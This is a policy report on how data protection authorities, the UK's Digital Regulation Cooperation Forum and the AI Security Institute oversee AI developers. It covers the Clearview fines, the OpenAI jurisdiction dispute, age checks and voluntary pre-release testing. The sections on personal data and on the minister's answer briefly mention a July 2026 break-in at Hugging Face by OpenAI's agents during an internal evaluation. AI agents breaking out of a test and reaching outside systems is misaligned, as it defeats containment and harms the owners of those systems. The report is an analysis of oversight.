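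Her rule is easy to apply, since everyone can see the date of a final decision, but it may leave nobody able to punish what OpenAI did at launch. *Establish, Then Escape?*, an analysis on the European Law Blog, notes that Ireland's authority comes from the Irish subsidiary, and doubts that this covers conduct that ended before Ireland recognised that subsidiary. If so, a company could launch a product across Europe, wait to see who investigates, then open an office and escape every pending case. The objection is serious, but no court has yet decided whether Ireland may act on the earlier conduct. The analysis suggests that the EU's Court of Justice may have to settle the point.

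OpenAI has therefore won without anyone deciding whether it trained ChatGPT lawfully. In March the Garante was waiting for the court's reasons before considering an appeal. The AI Act avoids this kind of dispute for general-purpose models because the AI Office supervises them wherever in the EU the developer has its office.

### DeepSeek and Character.AI

On 30 January 2025 the Garante blocked DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot company, from processing the data of people in Italy. The Cross-Border Data Forum attributes the ban to the company's failure to engage with the GDPR's requirements, and reported in March 2026 that the ban was still in place. The Garante's ban on ChatGPT was much shorter, mainly because OpenAI, unlike DeepSeek, negotiated.

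A ban of this kind protects people from handing over more data, but it does little about data that a company has already collected. It also stops Italians from using the product, and DeepSeek could do without one country. About a dozen European authorities are investigating the company at the same time, according to *Establish, Then Escape?*. DeepSeek has no establishment in the EU, so no lead authority can take over. Supporters of a single regulator complain of this kind of duplication.

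The Garante has since fined another chatbot company, Character.AI, whose weak age checks eSafety had exposed in March. The Italian news agency Radiocor (2026) reported the €158,000 penalty on 9 July 2026. This was about 1% of the fine that the Rome court had cancelled. The Garante found fault with the company's privacy information, protection of children and age checks, and with its delays in assessing the risks to personal data and naming a representative in the EU. Only companies without an EU establishment need such a representative, so the Garante did not have to defer to a lead authority as it should have done with OpenAI.

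### Clearview AI and the uncollected fines

Clearview AI, an American company, copies photographs of faces from websites and social media. A customer who uploads a picture of a stranger gets back other pictures of the same person, with links to the pages they came from. According to noyb, an Austrian privacy group, the company claims to have collected more than 60 billion photographs and sells its service mainly to law enforcement.

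In May 2021 campaign groups complained about Clearview to the authorities of Austria, France, Greece, Italy and the UK. Privacy International's *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe* records that all five found its practices unlawful. All but Austria fined the company, and the Netherlands later imposed the largest fine.

| Country | Date of fine | Amount | Further action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | March 2022 | €20 million | Order to delete Italians' images and biometric data |
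| UK | May 2022 | £7.5 million | Order to stop and delete, under appeal with the fine |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million | Order to delete Greeks' images and biometric data |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million | Extra penalty in May 2023 for disobeying the order |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million | Up to €5.1 million more if the violations continued |

By April 2025 Clearview had not paid any of the EU fines or appealed against them, according to Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), a joint investigation with the Italian newsroom IrpiMedia. Clearview says that EU law does not apply to it because it has no offices or customers in the EU.

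The Greek case shows how little an authority can do when a company does not respond. Greece's foreign ministry tried to deliver the decision through its consulate in New York, but nobody from Clearview came to collect it. The tax office, which would normally collect the fine, could not because Clearview has no economic activity in Greece. Greece also has no treaty with the United States for enforcing such fines. A Greek official told Solomon that the authority had never expected payment and had chosen the maximum fine to "name and shame" the company.

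Since then the authorities have looked for other ways to pressure Clearview. The Dutch authority warned organisations in the Netherlands that they could face penalties for using the service, and began examining whether Clearview's directors were personally liable. France contacted the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer regulator. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria, where some data protection violations are crimes. The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025) reports that the company's executives could go to prison if it succeeds. The threat would matter most to executives who travel to Europe.

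The bans may have stopped European police forces from using Clearview, if the company is telling the truth about its customers, even though the fines remain unpaid. But Europeans' faces are still in the database, where an American agency can search for them. Clearview's former chief executive argued that it could not delete French residents' data because a photograph does not show where someone lives or what passport they hold. Yet the company told the data protection authority in Hamburg that it had deleted some data.

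A new AI regulator would find fines like those against Clearview no easier to collect. To collect them, a government would need a treaty or a way to act against the people and companies that Clearview depends on in Europe.

### Did the ICO have jurisdiction?

Clearview appealed against the British fine, and the courts have spent more than three years on whether the ICO could impose it. One question is whether an American company that copies photos of British people's faces is monitoring people in the UK, or doing something related to monitoring them. The other is whether the case falls outside the subject matter of the law, which does not cover some activities of states, such as foreign governments' policing.

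In October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal ruled against the ICO. *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment*, by the barristers' chambers 11KBW, explains that the First-tier Tribunal agreed with the ICO that Clearview's activities were within the law's territorial scope, but agreed with Clearview that they were outside its material scope. On that view, a private company could avoid data protection law by selling only to foreign police forces and governments.

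The Upper Tribunal reversed this in October 2025, accepting three of the ICO's four grounds of appeal. It held that Clearview's work related to monitoring the behaviour of UK residents, and that serving foreign agencies did not exempt the company. The ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025) presents the ruling as confirmation that the ICO can act wherever a company is based.

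That December the Upper Tribunal let Clearview appeal again, and the Court of Appeal listed the case for 19 to 21 October 2026. Clearview argued that its technology does not monitor behaviour and that an order to delete its data could end the business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). Privacy International, which intervened in the case, argued that working for foreign police gives no exemption (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*).

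Even if the ICO won the appeal, the First-tier Tribunal would still have to decide whether Clearview broke the law and whether £7.5 million was the right penalty. The appeal matters a great deal for companies that collect data about British people and sell the results elsewhere, but less for developers such as OpenAI, which the law covers anyway because they offer their chatbots to people in Britain.

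### How European authorities share a case

The one-stop shop gives each company something close to a single regulator for the whole EU, but other authorities can challenge that regulator's decisions. A cross-border case goes through the following steps.

1. The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities whose residents the case affects.
2. Those authorities have four weeks to object, and must give reasons.
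3. If the lead authority does not accept an objection, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board, where each national authority has a vote. The Board first needs a two-thirds majority, and a simple majority is enough if it cannot reach one in time.
4. The Board's decision is binding, and the lead authority has a month to issue a final decision that follows it.

There are exceptions. A national authority can handle a case that affects only people in its own country if the lead authority agrees, and any authority concerned can take temporary measures in an emergency. The Rome court found that none of these exceptions applied to the Garante's fine.

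Other European data protection authorities can overrule a lead authority, as they did in a case about WhatsApp. Ireland's Data Protection Commission had drafted a decision on how WhatsApp informed people about the use of their data. Authorities in several countries, including Germany, France and Italy, objected, and Ireland did not follow their objections. The European Data Protection Board then required a much higher fine than Ireland had planned, and the final penalty, in August 2021, was €225 million. Foreign authorities could not overrule a national AI regulator in this way, so a weak decision would stand unless a court or Parliament intervened.

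### What joint work on AI produced

The Board set up a taskforce on ChatGPT in April 2023, as authorities in Spain, Poland, France and several German states opened investigations. Its report, published in May 2024, contained only preliminary views. Soon after the Italian fine, an official from another country told a Cross-Border Data Forum contributor that their authority's decision on OpenAI would appear "imminently". By March 2026, no European authority except Italy's had published a final decision about ChatGPT's launch. The Rome court noted that many had passed their files to Ireland.

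A taskforce may be useful without producing decisions if it stops authorities from demanding contradictory changes. The European Data Protection Board's *Opinion 28/2024*, adopted in December 2024, was more useful because it addressed questions that every authority investigating a developer will face.

The Board concluded that a trained model is anonymous only if the chance of extracting someone's personal data from it is insignificant, and that authorities must judge this case by case. A model does not store its training material as a list of records, but people can sometimes get it to repeat parts of that material. A developer therefore cannot avoid the GDPR simply by saying that its model consists of numbers.

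The opinion also allows a developer to rely on legitimate interest to train a model, if it identifies the interest, shows that it needs the data to pursue that interest, and weighs the interest against the rights of the people concerned. Authorities can order remedies for unlawful training, up to deleting the model. A deployer that uses somebody else's model should check how the developer made it, which gives authorities a way to put pressure on developers through their customers.

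The Irish data protection authority had asked for the opinion because of a dispute with Meta. In June 2024 it persuaded Meta to pause its plan to train language models on public posts by adult Facebook and Instagram users in Europe. Meta resumed the plan in May 2025 with clearer notices, an easier way to object, and measures to strip identifying details from the data and filter the model's answers. The authority changed how one of the largest developers trained its models without issuing a final decision or a fine.

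Ireland went further against X, asking the Irish High Court in August 2024 to stop it from using Europeans' public posts to train Grok. X agreed to stop permanently, and the case ended that September. This was the first time a lead authority had used its emergency court powers over AI. The case shows that an authority can influence training before a company releases the model, which eSafety's removal notices cannot do.

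Both companies had reasons to cooperate, since they have large European businesses based in Dublin and months of delay would have hurt them more than changing their plans. The Cross-Border Data Forum still regards formal decisions as necessary, because they set precedents and clarify the rules for other companies. A small developer in Paris would learn much less from a private agreement with Meta than from a published ruling.

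### Slow cases and scarce fines

Cross-border cases can take years. The EU's General Court ruled in January 2025 that Ireland had to investigate part of a complaint about Meta's use of sensitive data. The complainant had filed it on 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply.

Between 2018 and 2023 only 1.3% of data protection cases in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) ended in a fine, according to Board figures that PPC Land cites. Many of these cases were small complaints that a company could settle with an apology or a correction, so the figure does not measure how authorities treat large developers. Large fines that go unpaid or are annulled are a better sign of trouble. By mid-2024 Ireland had imposed about €2.8 billion in fines, but noyb says that it has collected only 0.6%. Companies do not usually pay while an appeal is pending, which explains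 much of the gap. Some appeals succeed. In the same month as the OpenAI ruling, a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million fine on Amazon because the regulator had not properly assessed fault and proportionality, although the judges largely agreed that Amazon had broken the law.

Critics also distrust the Irish authority. Niamh Sweeney, who became one of its three commissioners in September 2025, had spent nearly eight years at Meta. Her former job does not show that she will favour Meta, and the authority did act against the company over AI training. But a company can influence which country's authority takes the lead in regulating it by choosing where to put its European headquarters, so a country that wants those headquarters has some reason to be lenient.

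Acting alone requires money that many authorities lack. Portugal's authority opened 3,201 cases in 2025 and imposed two fines totalling €47,000. One of its problems is a procedure that still requires defendants to send in paper originals, which its staff then scan. An authority like this is unlikely to win a long fight with a frontier developer.

To speed up cross-border cases, the EU adopted a regulation in November 2025 that gives the lead authority 15 months to finish an investigation, with up to 12 more for the most complex cases. It applies from April 2027. The regulation should help with cases that authorities leave untouched, but it does not shorten appeals, and it would not have saved the Italian fine. The Garante decided that case nine months after opening formal proceedings and lost because another authority had become the lead.

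In the same month the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR to reduce legal uncertainty for developers that train models on public data. If these changes pass, developers will find it easier to show a legitimate interest, and authorities may have less room to bargain with them as Ireland's authority did with Meta.

### What the ICO can examine

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces the UK version of the GDPR. It is outside the EU's one-stop shop, so it does not have to hand cases to Ireland's regulator. William Malcolm told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026 that the ICO had sufficient powers to intervene when an organisation breaks basic rules on accountability or transparency. The ICO has used those powers to investigate Grok.

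The Data (Use and Access) Act gives the ICO new powers to compel witnesses and demand technical reports. A report could establish, for instance, whether a developer has really removed the data it claims to have removed. The power to demand reports would not have helped Greece with Clearview, which ignored its fine and could have ignored a request for a report too.

Malcolm thought the ICO did some of its most effective work when it advised engineers who were still designing a product. The GDPR supports this by requiring organisations to build data protection into their systems from the start and to assess high-risk uses in writing. This advice leaves little public evidence, so outsiders have to take much of its value on trust. The ICO cannot veto a product's release if the company ignores its advice.

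Malcolm described filtering a model's answers as a substitute for deletion, but filtering works less well once the developer has published the model's weights. Suppose a chatbot repeats a false story that a man has a criminal record, and the ICO accepts a filter that stops it from answering questions about him. The filter protects him on the developer's own chatbot, but anyone who runs their own copy of the model can leave the filter out.

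Because data protection law covers only personal data, it also leaves out systems that affect people without identifying them. For example, a police system that sent more patrols to certain streets based on each street's past crime figures might hold no personal data, yet residents would feel its effects every day. The EHRC might have a case if the patrols mostly affected one ethnic group, but the ICO might have none.

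Malcolm said that with AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, it is often hard to see where in a chain of companies an automated decision happens, or even whether it happens in the UK. The ICO must write a code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which may settle some of these questions. In February it was still waiting for the government to lay the necessary regulations before Parliament.

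### Personal data and dangerous abilities

This record weakens the claim that existing regulators cannot reach the companies that build frontier models. The Garante got OpenAI to change ChatGPT within a month, and Ireland's regulator delayed Meta's training for most of a year, both without using a law written for AI. The regulators succeeded when they could interrupt a company's plans immediately and the company wanted to stay in their market. They had much less success with fines.

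However, data protection law let these authorities act only where personal data was involved. A biology model trained on protein sequences and laboratory manuals may use hardly any personal data. If it could help an amateur make a pathogen, the ICO would have no grounds to stop its release, but could more easily object to a harmless chatbot trained on stolen medical records.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents also falls mostly outside this law. A data protection authority could ask whether the agents reached anyone's personal data, whether the companies had kept it secure, and whether they reported a breach on time. It could require OpenAI to contain its next test better only if personal data was at risk. An order like the Garante's would have kept OpenAI from using Italians' data, but it would not have prevented the break-in, because the agents were running in an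 internal evaluation that did not depend on having customers in Italy.

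## What the UK's cooperation forum has achieved

The fourth disagreement is about whether separate regulators can work consistently by themselves, which supporters of a single AI regulator doubt. Since July 2020, the UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), the first forum of its kind, has been trying to coordinate its member regulators. It has never had any power over them.

### How the forum works

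The forum's founders were the ICO, Ofcom and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces competition and consumer law. The three already met in a wider group of UK regulators, but their launch document, *Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum*, argued that online platforms required "an even greater level of regulatory cooperation". The FCA began as an observer and became a full member in April 2021.

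Rijo (2026), in *DRCF*, illustrates the problem with the banner on a news site that asks readers to accept tracking. The ICO is responsible for whether readers have properly consented. The CMA also has an interest if a dominant platform designs its banner to steer people towards sharing data with it and away from its rivals. Scam adverts on the page would concern Ofcom, and adverts for unregulated investments the FCA.

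The four member regulators pay equal shares of the forum's costs. It had a core team of 16 in 2024/25 and about 20 by May 2026, according to Institute for Government figures that Rijo cites. Some staff are on secondment from the members. Kate Jones, the chief executive, runs the team, and the regulators' heads take turns as chair. Each autumn the forum asks outsiders what it should work on, and the heads then agree a plan for the following year. The call for 2025/26 drew 47 responses, about half from industry.

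The forum says it "does not provide formal advice or direction to member regulators". In the DRCF's *2025/26 Workplan* (2025), the members committed to finding and resolving conflicts in how their laws apply to AI, which they can do only by agreement.

### The AI and Digital Hub

In April 2024 the forum opened the AI and Digital Hub, a year-long, government-funded pilot. A company could ask the regulators about a new product and receive one free, informal answer. The product had to use AI or digital technology in a new way, offer some public benefit and be regulated by at least two of the forum's four members.

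One regulator led each answer, and specialists from the others contributed. Every regulator involved then had to approve the text through its own procedure. Directors from all four regulators met every fortnight to settle problems. The DRCF's *Laying the foundations for cross-regulatory innovation support* (2025) reports the results.

| | Result |
|---|---|
| Applications | 30 |
| Full answers | 9 |
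| Partial help | 11 |
| Time taken for accepted applications | 93 to 169 days, against a target of eight weeks |
| Anonymised case studies published | 8 |
| Total cost | £1,269,248, including £256,009 to set it up |

The fastest answer took about two-thirds longer than the target, and the slowest took three times the target time. Some of the delay had little to do with coordination, because applicants often asked vague questions that a single regulator would also have had to help them clarify. But the four regulators also had different approval procedures and different views on how much risk to take in giving advice. A small company waiting to launch could have run out of money in five and a half months.

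The Hub cost about £141,000 for each full answer, or £63,000 for each organisation it helped. These figures make the Hub look worse than it was, because they include the evaluation, a marketing campaign and other costs that a permanent service could spread over many more answers. The case studies may also have helped companies that never applied. Even so, helping thousands of companies this way would be expensive.

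The forum hired a consultancy, the Centre for Strategy & Evaluation Services, to evaluate its free advice to companies. Companies told the evaluators that the advice saved them time and money. One said it would otherwise have launched in the UK without knowing which rules applied, and another made the UK a priority market after receiving its answer. These accounts are encouraging, but they come from a small group and do not show how similar companies fared without the advice. The regulators learned to share early drafts, but the forum conceded that its answers were not yet fully cohesive.

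The evaluators recommended keeping the Hub, expanding it modestly and adding other services. In October 2025 the forum launched a Thematic Innovation Hub, which brings companies and regulators together to discuss a chosen subject. The first subject was AI agents, with a webinar, policy sessions and roundtables in London and Edinburgh. The forum said it would still offer informal advice, but with more emphasis on these events. One roundtable can reach many companies without four sets of officials approving an answer for each, but a company is less likely to get a joint answer about its own product.

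Some applicants to the original Hub knew too little about the law to ask a useful question. A library of digital regulation may help them more cheaply. DRCF's *News & Events* records that the forum received £800,000 in September 2025 to create one as a "one-stop-shop". A good library would show a company which rules apply to it, but where two rules conflict, it could help only if the regulators had already agreed on an answer.

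### What joint statements changed

The CMA and the ICO issued the first joint statement in May 2021, when Google was planning to replace the cookies that advertisers use to track people across the web. Google's project, called Privacy Sandbox, might have protected privacy while leaving rival advertising companies more dependent on Google. The regulators said that competition and data protection were "complementary agendas" and updated an agreement that let them share information. They later jointly monitored commitments Google had made to the CMA. This monitoring is probably the statement's best result, and it depended on the CMA's own powers over Google.

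Other joint work has cleared up conflicts that companies feared. Banks and online platforms had asked when they could share personal data to catch fraudsters. In November 2024 the ICO published advice that data protection law allows this if they do it responsibly and proportionately. In March 2025 the CMA and the ICO published an article telling developers that the laws they enforce are compatible with both open and closed releases of AI models. A developer might otherwise have expected the CMA to favour open release, to help competitors, and the ICO to oppose it, to protect people whose data is in the model. The article does not solve the ICO's problem of how to remove a person's data from a model that anyone can copy.

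Joint statements can also fall behind the law. The CMA and the ICO had planned to update their 2021 statement in 2024/25, but dropped the plan when the timetable for new data protection legislation changed.

### Age checks

Age checks are a harder case because two laws seem to require opposite things. The Online Safety Act, which Ofcom enforces, requires services that allow pornography to keep children away from it with "highly effective" age checks. Data protection law requires them to collect no more data than they need. A website could meet the Online Safety Act's requirement by demanding a passport from every visitor and keeping a copy, but it would then hold a list of named people who watch pornography, which a thief could steal. The least intrusive check is a box that says "I am over 18", but a child can tick it.

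The two requirements are compatible because they concern different features of the check. Online safety law sets how well the check must work, and data protection law limits what data the company collects and how long it keeps them. The website could hire a specialist firm to examine a passport or estimate the visitor's age from a photograph, tell the website only whether the person is an adult, and delete the image. If the method is accurate enough, the website can satisfy both regulators without learning anyone's name.

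Ofcom and the ICO did most of their work on this overlap while Ofcom was writing its rules. According to DRCF's *2024/25 Annual Report* (2025), they agreed in May 2024 how they would cooperate, and Ofcom consulted the ICO throughout as it drafted its codes and guidance. The Hub also published a case study on how a platform could run a highly effective age check. The two regulators planned to issue a further joint statement in autumn 2025 on how services should follow both laws when managing risks to children, and to coordinate their contact with companies that interest them both.

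This approach leaves some difficult choices unresolved. Software that estimates age from a face can be wrong by several years, so a website might admit only people who look at least 25 and ask everyone else for a document. Many 20-year-olds would then have to show a passport. Lowering the threshold to 20 would spare most of them but let in more 17-year-olds. The ICO could reasonably prefer the lower threshold and Ofcom the higher one, and the forum has no way to choose between them.

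The case also does not show what voluntary cooperation can do by itself. The forum helped Ofcom and the Information Commissioner, but the Online Safety Act already required Ofcom to consult the Commissioner on its codes.

### Shared training and research

The forum has made it cheaper for its members to learn about AI. In 2024/25 its training sessions for regulators' staff drew more than 1,000 attendances. It runs a scheme that moves graduates between the members, and 37 people had joined a new mentoring programme in digital skills. It also surveyed 4,000 consumers and 750 organisations that develop or deploy generative AI. The forum estimates that joint AI research probably saved each member £200,000. This estimate assumes that each member would otherwise have paid for a similar study, which is plausible for regulators of this size.

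This work does little to ease the shortage of specialists who can examine a model. The core team coordinates and does research, and a member that wants to test a chatbot still has to use its own engineers or find outside help. In June 2026 the forum published lessons from its members' use of generative AI. Those lessons may make staff more productive, but they will not give the smaller regulators a testing team.

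The DRCF's plan for 2026/27 creates a Research Lab to coordinate its members' research, according to a summary by the forum (DRCF, 2026). The forum will also study which AI risks consumers will accept and review the measures for managing them. Regulation Tomorrow's *DRCF publishes call for input in relation to consumer interest and AI* (2026) reports that in June the forum asked the public which risks people feel exposed to and how far they would tolerate them in return for the benefits of AI. The forum also asked what tools regulators, companies and consumers have to keep those risks tolerable without restricting AI too much.

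The second question comes close to the missing review of regulatory gaps. But it covers people as consumers, so it is unlikely to include a worker whose employer's software wrongly flags him for discipline. If the forum finds a gap, it will have to persuade ministers to close it.

### AI agents and the launch of Muse

The forum had a chance to act on AI agents before a product reached the public. An agent that books a holiday may handle personal data, spend money and choose between competing airlines, which are matters for at least three of the forum's members. In 2026 the forum published a foresight paper on agents. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* lists its four themes as governance, data protection and cybersecurity, consumer rights, and competition. The law firm notes that the paper is not regulatory policy, although it tells companies that existing law still applies.

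Companies at the Thematic Innovation Hub asked for common standards covering everything a customer does with an AI agent, according to takeaways that the DRCF (2026) published in April. They also wanted rules that depend on how much an agent can do without supervision. One idea was for an agent's permission to expire when its task was done, so that an agent looking for a mortgage would stop once the customer had one.

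On 30 October the four regulators issued a joint statement, the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), on how the laws they enforce apply to personal agents and how they would work together. On 16 November they wrote jointly to the chancellor, two other cabinet ministers and the AI minister. Loosemore's *Latest Agentic Score* (2026) quotes their complaint that companies' engagement "has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators".

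Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in the UK on 24 November. The CMA (2026) announced that day that Meta had told it of the plans several weeks earlier and had made its terms and conditions fairer after the CMA intervened. The CMA had also been preparing for such products with the forum's other three members. The four set up one online form on which people can describe problems with agents, whether these involve consumer rights, privacy or payments. The CMA and the ICO also published joint advice on limiting what an agent can do without permission.

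The regulators were much better prepared than they had been for the Grok scandal, when they opened separate cases after the harm had begun. Customers got fairer terms on the first day, without a new authority. But the CMA won the change by applying consumer law, and might have done so without the forum. It also relied on Meta telling it about the launch. Neither the forum nor the CMA has described any power to make every developer give such notice, and the letter to ministers suggests that some had not.

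Coordination has also not given companies a single set of instructions. The CMA had already issued its own guidance on agents, and the day before Muse's launch the FCA, the financial regulator, published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out its expectations of financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. A small company building an agent that shops and pays has to read all of these documents, even if they are consistent.

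Loosemore, who helped to set up the Government Digital Service, says that people will also use agents to deal with public services, perhaps to claim a benefit or apply for a school place. He knew of no senior figure in government who had published a position on this. The forum's members are poorly placed to solve the problem because the four regulators mainly oversee markets and companies. Someone whose agent filled in a benefit claim wrongly would need an answer from the department that runs the benefit.

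### The regulators outside

Every quarter the forum holds a roundtable with 13 non-member bodies, including the MHRA, the EHRC and the Bank of England, to discuss subjects such as AI governance and supervisory technology. The EHRC, the Bank and the energy regulator Ofgem also took part in the forum's work on AI transparency, which followed a workshop on fairness. The EHRC has taught members' staff how equality law applies to AI, but it has no vote on what the forum does next.

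The Hub's joint answers did not cover every regulator a company might need. The developer of a therapy chatbot could have asked the ICO how to handle health data and the CMA how to advertise fairly. It would also have needed to know whether its product was a medical device, but the MHRA did not take part in the Hub. A recruitment company worried about discrimination would have had the same difficulty, because the EHRC did not take part either.

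Admitting more regulators would fill these gaps but slow the forum down. The Hub's record supports Andrew Breeze's view that four members is about right, since answers involving no more than four regulators already took three to six months. But a company with a medical chatbot does not need advice from Ofgem, so the forum could bring in the MHRA or the EHRC for a single case without giving either a permanent seat.

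### Should the forum have powers in law?

Rijo recounts that in December 2021 the Lords committee for communications and digital policy described the forum as "a small step in the right direction". The committee wanted Parliament to establish it in statute with an independent chair, rename it the Digital Regulation Board and let it resolve conflicts between its members. The government refused in March 2022, arguing that a body able to direct regulators might "confuse issues of regulator independence and accountability".

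The government had a point. Suppose the board ordered Ofcom to accept a less intrusive age check, and children then got past it. Ofcom could tell Parliament that it had followed orders, and the board could say that child safety was Ofcom's responsibility. The members take a similar position. Each remains individually accountable under the forum's terms, and Ofcom wants any coordinating body to delegate to Ofcom.

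Parliament could avoid most of this difficulty with a narrower legal duty that requires regulators to consult one another and explain any disagreement, without letting anyone overrule them. It has already moved in this direction for competition in digital markets, where a 2024 Act includes provisions to help the CMA coordinate with other regulators. The new regime began in January 2025. By that April, according to the workplan, the CMA had signed agreements with the FCA, the ICO and Ofcom, and the four were meeting regularly about forthcoming cases. The CMA was working with Ofcom on the news industry in its investigation of Google search, and with the FCA on digital wallets in its investigation of Apple and Google.

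These arrangements appeared quickly, perhaps because the members had spent four years getting to know one another, so it is hard to separate the Act's effect from the forum's. But regulators often need legal permission to share a company's confidential information with one another, and in 2025, almost five years after its launch, the forum was still planning to review those permissions. If the review finds that the law forbids a useful exchange, only Parliament can change the law.

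### Forums in the Netherlands and Canada

Other countries have copied the British design. The Netherlands set up its Digital Regulation Cooperation Platform in 2021, bringing together the regulators for competition, media, data protection and financial markets. Australia set up a forum in 2022 and Canada in 2023, and the Canadian forum spent its first year studying AI. In *Collaborative Oversight*, Cramer, a doctoral researcher in Canada, compared the DRCF with these three forums and one in Ireland, and found that none of the five had yet produced a joint regulation.

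That test is demanding for bodies that were not set up to make rules, and the DRCF would do better if the changes to Meta's terms counted. But the Dutch and Canadian forums have published too little for anyone to apply an easier test. Cramer rated the DRCF the most transparent of the five, while the Dutch and Canadian forums had no websites of their own. Outside research is also scarce. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow whose academics have studied the DRCF from the inside, notes that fieldwork within regulators is still rare.

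Cramer also criticises the forums for adding members after starting work, as Britain's did with the FCA and Canada's did with the Copyright Board more than a year after its launch. Each newcomer has to catch up, which can delay work on pressing subjects. Cramer recommends that countries first study how online platforms make their money and then decide which regulators to include. That would be difficult for AI, since a general-purpose model can be used in almost any regulator's field.

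## Technical advisers without legal powers

The DRCF's members can ignore its advice and still act, because each has its own powers. The companies that build frontier models answer to no equivalent British regulator, except on matters such as personal data. Since 2023 Britain has relied on UK AISI to persuade them, in the belief that they will listen to a respected tester. Australia adopted a similar approach in December 2025 and gave it up within a year.

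### The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation

Before UK AISI, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), which opened in 2018, also advised on AI from inside a British government department. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, CDEI was at first a candidate to become an independent body with a legal right to scrutinise the public sector's algorithms. The Committee on Standards in Public Life backed that independence in its 2020 review.

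Ministers rejected the idea in September 2021. John Whittingdale, the minister for data, said the centre should focus on "current government priorities" and help carry out the government's data and AI policy. Given those aims, he thought its status as an expert committee was adequate and did not plan to put it on a statutory footing. The centre would also stop reporting to Parliament separately from its department (UK Parliament, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*, 2021). Whittingdale's reasoning is consistent, since a body that carries out ministers' policy hardly needs independence from them, but he had first removed the part of the centre's job that did need it.

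The centre then disappeared in stages. In 2023 the government closed the centre's advisory board of outside experts without announcing it, and changed the board's web page in a way that sent no alert to subscribers. In February 2024 the centre became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, a name meant to reflect its work on tools for using AI responsibly, according to the government's notice, *The CDEI is now the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit*. Eleven months later ministers divided that work between the Government Digital Service and a new AI Opportunities Unit. The last post on the unit's blog was *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025).

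The work may have survived quite well, because the teams that took it over are larger and closer to the departments that use AI. But the government lost the prospect of someone outside its own policy team telling it where regulation was failing. The missing review of regulatory gaps is the sort of job the Committee on Standards had in mind for the centre.

Ministers made all of these changes without an Act of Parliament, and they could do the same to UK AISI, as Lord Tarassenko warned the Lords in June. But UK AISI would be much harder to close quietly, because it has a far larger public profile, a promise of £120 million in new money and relationships with developers that other governments want. A minister who wanted to weaken it would probably redirect it, as Whittingdale did with the centre, and leave its name and budget unchanged.

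### How UK AISI gets to see a model

The institute's best-known work is testing frontier models before the public can use them. It looks for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for ways around the safeguards meant to block such requests. It has no legal right to access a model, so the developer can choose at every stage whether to cooperate.

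1. The developer decides whether to tell the institute that a new model is coming.
2. It decides what to hand over. A tester learns most from two versions, one with the safeguards in place and one without, because a model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to answer it.
3. It decides how long the institute gets. Some faults show up in an afternoon, but a careful study of whether a model helps a novice with laboratory work can take weeks.
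4. It decides what to do with the results. It can fix the fault, delay the release, or thank the institute and release the model anyway.

This arrangement began badly. In 2024 the Commons science committee was "concerned" by suggestions that the institute had been unable to get access to unreleased models, Computer Weekly reported. By May 2026 a minister told Parliament that the institute was one of the only laboratories in the world to have engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models. The statement, in the parliamentary record Westminster Brief, mentions Anthropic's Mythos, which had caused alarm about AI and hacking. "Engaged with" could mean anything from a full test to a meeting, and engaging with every company does not mean seeing every model or update. Even so, access clearly improved a great deal in two years without any new law.

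The institute has also had good results. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release, and ministers say that Anthropic, OpenAI and others strengthened their safeguards in response. Ten other countries, including France and Japan, have set up similar bodies, often with British help. A statutory regulator set up on the Online Safety Act's timetable would have missed several generations of models.

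Developers have good reasons to cooperate. They get skilled testers for free, and they can tell customers and politicians that a government has examined their model. Those reasons hold as long as the faults are cheap to fix. If a developer is two weeks from a release that it expects to earn billions, and the institute concludes that the safeguards against misuse need two more months of work, cooperation becomes expensive. A rival may also be about to release a similar model. The institute's access is weak evidence of what the developer would do then, because a company can be generous with access and still disagree about the result.

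Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the institute's way of working is under threat because it depends on the laboratories' goodwill. They want it to prove its value beyond those relationships. Laboratories can stop cooperating for reasons unconnected with Britain. An American developer might show a model with strong hacking abilities only to officials in Washington, by its own choice or at its government's request, and the institute would have no grounds to object.

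The institute can test some models without the developer's cooperation. When a Chinese company publishes a model's weights, British testers can download them and examine the model as closely as they like. But by then the model can't be recalled, so they can only warn people about it. Voluntary access therefore matters most for the closed models of a few American companies, and a legal power would matter most there too.

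The institute also sees little of what companies do with a model before deciding to release it. In April 2026 an MP or peer asked the government about requiring independent safety assessments before anyone develops AI systems with dangerous offensive capabilities. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, replied that the vast majority of AI should be regulated at the point of use, and that the institute's role was to gather evidence about the risks (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). His answer does not fit the question very well, since the Hugging Face break-in three months later happened before any point of use.

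In her September letter about that incident, Chi Onwurah also asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons). Three days later the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that it had asked for a meeting in July and had received no definite reply for almost two months. Part of that delay fell in the summer recess, and the institute gave evidence in October. But an institute inside a department answers to Parliament mainly through the department's ministers, as the CDEI did after 2021, so MPs who want to know whether a developer ignored its advice also have to rely on requests.

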